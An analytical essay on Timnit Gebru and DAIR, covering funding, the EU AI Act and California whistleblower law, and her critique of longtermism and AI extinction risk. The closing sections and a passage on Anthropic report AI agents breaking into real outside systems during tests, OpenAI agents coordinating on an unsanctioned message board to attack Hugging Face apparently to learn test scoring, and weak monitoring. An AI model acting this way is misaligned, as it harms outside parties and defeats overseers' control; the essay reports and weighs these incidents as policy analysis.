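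DAIR's other projects include research on wage theft, surveillance technology at borders, and anti-racist protests at universities in the United States and Canada. Some projects grew out of others. In *Through to Thriving*, Navaroli (2025) interviewed Gebru about her attempts to report hateful posts in Tigrinya, her first language, during the Tigray war. Gebru wanted to study how the platforms dealt with these posts, but her group first had to develop language tools. The same work led her to ask what the internet would look like if its designers had people like her grandmother in mind, who spoke only Tigrinya and could not read or write. She told Navaroli that critics spend so much time telling companies what not to do that they never build anything themselves. DAIR started a series called Possible Futures to give its staff room to try building things.

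On 30 September 2026 Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize founded in 1980, alongside a Pakistani human-rights lawyer, a Georgian legal group and a network of women farmers in southern Africa. The jury chose them from 200 nominations, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) cites her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", so the award recognizes her political stand at least as much as DAIR's research.

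### Money, size and access

DAIR became an independent nonprofit in March 2024. Its first full tax return, republished on the website Siviq, covers the year to June 2025. DAIR took in $7.13 million that year, nearly all of it from donations, and spent $1.70 million. That left $5.43 million, enough for about three years at the same rate of spending. In late 2025, DAIR listed about 14 staff members and fellows, plus student interns and advisers, including Bender. Those listed also include a former Amazon delivery driver, a radio journalist who has negotiated the release of kidnapped refugees, and the lead organiser of a group for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

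The obvious objection is that Gebru has exchanged dependence on a company for dependence on foundations. The Ford Foundation alone has committed $3.35 million: $1 million in October 2021 (*Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*), $1.1 million in 2023, and $1.25 million in its latest grant, which ended in September 2026 (*General Support*). The MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR $800,000 in 2025 (*The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*), and the Rockefeller Foundation gave it nearly $200,000 in 2022 (*Grants to Black in AI and DAIR*, 2022). A foundation can choose questions through its grants just as a company can, and these funders share much of Gebru's outlook; they would be as surprised as she would if a DAIR study concluded that facial recognition had made policing fairer.

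This objection has two decent replies. The foundations don't sell AI, so they lose nothing if DAIR finds that a product is harmful. The 2025 grants from Ford and MacArthur are also for general support, so DAIR chooses its own projects, and its reserve would let it survive the loss of a funder. Neither reply addresses Gebru's power as founder. She may appoint up to four directors, and the board cannot change the rules that give her this right without her written consent. In mid-2025 the board consisted of Gebru, Noble and wa Maina. These terms protect DAIR from a takeover, but a researcher there who clashed with Gebru would have few people to appeal to, which is odd for an institute she founded after her own dispute with managers at Google.

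DAIR's small size limits it more than its funding sources do. TIME concedes that DAIR could only ever run a handful of studies. Its annual budget of $1.7 million pays for interviews, maps and tools for neglected languages, but not for training or extensively testing the largest models. Gebru argues that the largest models are a bad idea anyway. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, she called for many small organisations that each curate data for their own community, train modest models on it and pool their resources. That is a sensible way to produce a good Tigrinya translator. But people will build the most capable systems even if Gebru objects, and her approach doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether those systems are dangerous.

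Outsiders need access to do that. *Gender Shades* required only products that anyone could buy, but the riskiest behaviour may now appear in a model before its release or in internal records. The mistaken energy estimate is a small example of the problem, since only Google knew how it had run the computation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had some of this access when it examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's precautions. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic showed METR but left out of the public version led METR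 to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So reviewers who depended on a company's cooperation still criticised it on a central question, and they learned something DAIR could not have. But Anthropic granted this access and can refuse it next time, which gives reviewers who hope to return a reason to be gentle. A legal right of access would be better than either working outside the industry or relying on a company's permission.

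Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Gebru's remark about propaganda. The company disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems four times during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, when it could have blamed the mistake alone. On Gebru's account, a company would suppress this kind of finding. A sceptic can answer that Anthropic benefits from a reputation for candour and that nobody outside knows what it has kept back. Both are fair points, and the UK government's testers reported a separate incident themselves. Still, companies do sometimes publish damaging research about their own products, and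 it is wrong to call that research propaganda.

### Whether to leave

In his October 2026 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, urged staff who care about safety to quit the leading laboratories, a conclusion much like Gebru's. The agreement is notable because Bengio is mainly worried about people losing control of very capable AI, which is not the danger Gebru has spent her career on.

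The problem with this advice is that someone has to be inside a company to see what goes wrong there. If every careful researcher leaves, the next order to withdraw a paper will go to somebody who obeys it, and no outsider will hear of it. Hanna calls Google's Ethical AI team one of the most inclusive she has worked in, but she and Baker left because they no longer believed the team could change the company. It probably makes sense to stay while one can still publish or stop something, and to leave when one's main contribution is to make the employer look responsible, though it is hard to tell from the inside when that point has come.

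Gebru's own proposals depend on some people staying in the industry. She wanted legal protection for tech workers because they are often the first line of defence against harmful AI.

### What became of the two remedies

TIME reports that Gebru wanted rules defining which uses of AI are unacceptable and setting better limits on the rest. The European Union's AI Act, still a draft when the article appeared, does roughly that. It came into force in August 2024. Its bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover, among other things, police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data, though it is less detailed than a datasheet.

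The EU AI Act's stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, after industry had lobbied for more time. Gebru said the most important thing was to curb the power of AI companies, but the Act regulates only their products.

TIME's discussion of worker protection cites California's Silenced No More Act, which it says came into force in October 2021. The governor signed the act that month, but it took effect on 1 January 2022. It stops employers from using confidentiality agreements to silence people about harassment or discrimination at work, but it does not help employees who think a product is dangerous.

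California filled part of that gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models may not punish employees who assess or manage safety risks for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. But the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would not protect an employee for warning that a model had absorbed racist text or used too much energy, so it would not have protected Gebru for writing the Stochastic Parrots paper.

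## Gebru's criticism of longtermism and of AI extinction risk

The TIME article contains one remark by Gebru about large-scale AI catastrophe. In an unpublished essay from the mid-2010s, she wrote that she worried about the future of AI not because of "the risk of rogue machines taking over", but because the men building it were so alike. The article mentions neither longtermism nor effective altruism. Gebru criticized both later, in an essay, a public statement, an academic paper and many interviews.

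Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good, and part of it works on the dangers of AI. Many of its supporters also hold longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

In a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she first heard the argument for putting AI first in the early 2010s. Someone who had been to an effective-altruism conference told her that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligent machine outweighed everything else, because so many people will live in the future. Torres, who was a longtermist for years before turning against the idea, illustrates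 the argument with numbers. By one estimate, 10⁵⁸ people could live in the part of the universe we can reach, so a project that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion, or 10⁻¹⁸, would save 10⁴⁰ lives on average. By this reasoning, no anti-poverty programme could compete, because only 1.3 billion people are in severe poverty today.

Gebru thought this was ridiculous, and many longtermists are uneasy about it too. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan points out that philosophers in these circles generally treat such arguments as paradoxes and try to avoid their conclusions. Brennan was writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, but the point is fair.

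One can reject longtermism and still worry about AI extinction risk, because the worry doesn't depend on counting future people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. A 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive now amounts to 400 million expected deaths. The survey answers are guesses, but a probability fifty times lower would still mean 8 million expected deaths.

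Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, and this seems true for Gebru too. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She now says AI will not do this because "magical machine gods don't exist".

### From an essay to an acronym

Gebru's first long attack on effective altruism, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", appeared in Wired at the end of November 2022. Weeks earlier, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed. Bankman-Fried was a leading donor to the movement and a large early investor in Anthropic. Gebru argued that the movement and its billionaires had captured the idea of AI safety with their money, and were funding the very systems they called dangerous.

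In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter that cited the Stochastic Parrots paper and asked AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and McMillan-Major objected within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complaining that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They also wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," a line reprinted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023)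 and the basis for much of Gebru's later position.

Gebru and Torres published their fullest version in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas that they believe drive the pursuit of human-level AI:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human bodies and minds
- extropianism, its first organised form
- singularitarianism, the expectation that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses us
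- cosmism, the hope of colonising and re-engineering the universe
- rationalism, a community that tries to reason better
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Torres says the acronym began as a convenience, because the same people kept turning up under several of these headings.

### Testing a system without a defined purpose

The best argument in the First Monday paper comes from the same engineering habits as Gebru's datasheets. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that can match people at any intellectual task. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can make such a system safe, because without a defined purpose "one cannot design appropriate tests" of what people should and should not use it for. Their remedy, as Anuja Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is to build systems with a clear and limited job. AI companies also disagree on what AGI is. Globaia's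 *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects several definitions, including OpenAI's, which refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work".

*Gender Shades* partly supports Gebru and Torres. The products it tested performed only one task, so a single set of portraits was enough to reveal and measure their unfairness, but this narrow purpose had not made them fair.

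Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) reach a related conclusion mathematically. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI. Their argument resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Suppose a program asks the AI whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite of what the AI predicts. If the AI gives no answer, the program runs forever. Any prediction would be false, so a safe AI must give none. A person who trusts the AI can therefore conclude that the program runs forever, but the AI cannot say so without making itself wrong.

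The definitions are so strict that the theorem has little bearing on real products. Every human expert also makes some false claims, and few customers need help with puzzles designed to make one particular machine fail.

Testers can also check for specific dangers, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, without listing every possible use. Passing those tests doesn't show that the model is safe in other ways. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's evidence and still doubted that it could rule out misaligned behaviour. Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can currently certify a general-purpose system as safe for any use, but if they mean that testing one is pointless, they are wrong.

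People who fear that AI will cause human extinction often share much of Gebru's doubt about the technology. Brennan describes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as believing that nobody knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, and that research should therefore pause indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Gebru still expect very different things from the technology.

### Descent from eugenics

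DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the goal of AGI as "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". Torres distinguishes early eugenicists, who tried to control who had children, from a second wave who hoped to improve individuals directly, for example by genetic engineering. Transhumanism links the two waves. Globaia dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised it. In the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later a founder of longtermism, sent a racist email to the extropians' mailing list, for which he apologised in 2023.

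Much of this history is accurate, but the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced regression into statistics, and ProPublica used a modern form of regression to look for racial bias in COMPAS. No one rejects ProPublica's analysis because of Galton. Whether AI could escape human control depends on the machines and the people running them, not on Huxley's opinions.

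Gebru and Torres make a better version of the claim when they argue that the old prejudices survive among people building AGI and lead to products that harm marginalised groups. Offensive quotations from prominent figures can't establish that. Better evidence would be, for instance, a finding that laboratories with close ties to these ideas produce more biased models than other laboratories. COMPAS and the face classifiers treated groups unequally, but neither was an attempt at AGI, so TESCREAL probably didn't cause their errors.

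Brennan also doubts that the seven sets of ideas form one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Both men assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, but Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, such as a belief in elections. In Brennan's view, the acronym helps outsiders notice shared assumptions but misleads them when it implies that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone working towards AGI subscribes to the bundle.

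Much of Brennan's essay is about Torres, who has called for an end to technological innovation and economic growth. That part hardly applies to Gebru, whose institute builds language tools.

### Distraction from present harms

Gebru's most influential criticism is probably that talk of extinction distracts people from harm already happening. Lennard (2026) repeated it in September in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writing that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines". The issue is also personal for Gebru. She told the Truthdig audience that when CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his. He actually said they weren't "as existentially serious", which is milder but still ranks them lower.

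Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited online. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

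The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been chance. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones throughout.

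One contrary result came from the second study, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they corrected for the chance that some would appear to be supported by luck. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third study did not reproduce the result, though it had no British participants. That is a better reason to discount the result than a p-value so close to the cut-off.

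The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show what years of such headlines do. Participants could also rate every danger as serious without having to choose among them. Gebru's complaint is largely about legislators and foundations, whose time and money are limited.

The evidence on those groups is thinner. California's protection for AI whistleblowers leaves out discrimination, which fits Gebru's argument, though the state also adopted separate rules in 2025 on discrimination by automated hiring systems. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat. Sanders may have given that panel time he would otherwise have spent on workers, or fear of extinction may be why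 he looked at AI at all. An AI researcher interviewed by Democracy Now! named mass unemployment and human extinction in the same sentence, so one person can hold both concerns. Settling this would require comparing budgets and bills from before and after extinction became a mainstream topic.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast on 1 October, Gebru said AI executives were engaged in regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. She said they advertised their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and lobbied for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing law.

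Her recent example was a set of voluntary safety standards that President Trump and the industry's leaders had signed at the White House two days earlier. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google among those present. Because the standards are voluntary, companies can abandon them. *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026) discusses Google's July proposal for an industry-based regulator under a federal agency, modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Google would leave less capable, widely used systems to existing law. Federal oversight makes the proposal more than self-regulation, but the industry would still have a large part in regulating its most powerful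 products.

It is less clear that the companies got these terms because of fears of extinction. In the remarks that Goodman quotes, Trump called the executives "the most brilliant people in the world" and promised to keep America's lead. A government that wants to keep that lead has its own reasons to be lenient with the companies.

Gebru's charge of self-interest fits Musk well. She told the Truthdig audience that he signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company the next day. Her timing is wrong, but he had registered the company about two weeks before the date on the letter, which supports her charge at least as well. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, his foundation was also a major donor to the institute that organised the letter.

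The charge fits other people badly. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio now urges safety-minded staff to leave the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning of extinction and, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that governments should "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", and a company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for its main project to be made a crime.

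Gebru acknowledges that Bengio was never part of the TESCREAL world. She knew him, and his brother Samy, who was her manager at Google, took the opposite view. She wonders whether scientists like Bengio want to feel important. Perhaps some do, but that doesn't refute their arguments. Sincere people can also be useful to cynical ones. American preachers and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. An AI company could likewise welcome a sincere warning if it led to rules that only large firms could afford to follow.

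Some of her argument is hard to test. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were playing up the danger because they wanted defence contracts and were about to sell shares to the public, and then that they were using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. If her theory fits both outcomes, neither can test it. Calling the systems faulty also doesn't show that claims about their power are only marketing. Seven weeks after the October interview, Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A system can be both unreliable and very powerful, and many of the people warning about extinction fear that combination.

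### The break-ins of 2026

Critics have often called loss of control speculative, which was reasonable in 2023 but even then was a weak reason to ignore the danger. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, defends the basic risk-management rule that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before one can safely ignore it. Applied without limit, that rule would justify acting on even a minuscule chance of affecting the 10⁵⁸ future people, but researchers put this risk at a few per cent, which is far too high for that objection to apply.

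By the end of 2026, loss of control as a whole could no longer be called "speculative". In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Claude models had also broken into real systems during Anthropic's tests. In all of these cases, nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders.

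None of this came close to extinction. The OpenAI agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the company scored the test, which is far from seizing power. A permanent loss of control would require much more capable agents and people who fail to stop them. That is still a forecast, although the argument for it now starts from an actual event.

Gebru's emphasis on the people who build AI systems applies to the same events. People at OpenAI decided how to isolate the agents, and people at Anthropic connected a supposed simulation to the internet. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. This is the kind of accountability Gebru has asked for. Warnings about loss of control could help the state's case, because a company that has told the public its systems might escape control will find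 it difficult to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an escape.

Liability works less well as the possible damage grows. A court can order a company to pay for a break-in, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough disaster there may be nobody left to sue. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the same point about prevention, arguing that with severe risks "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding what to do.
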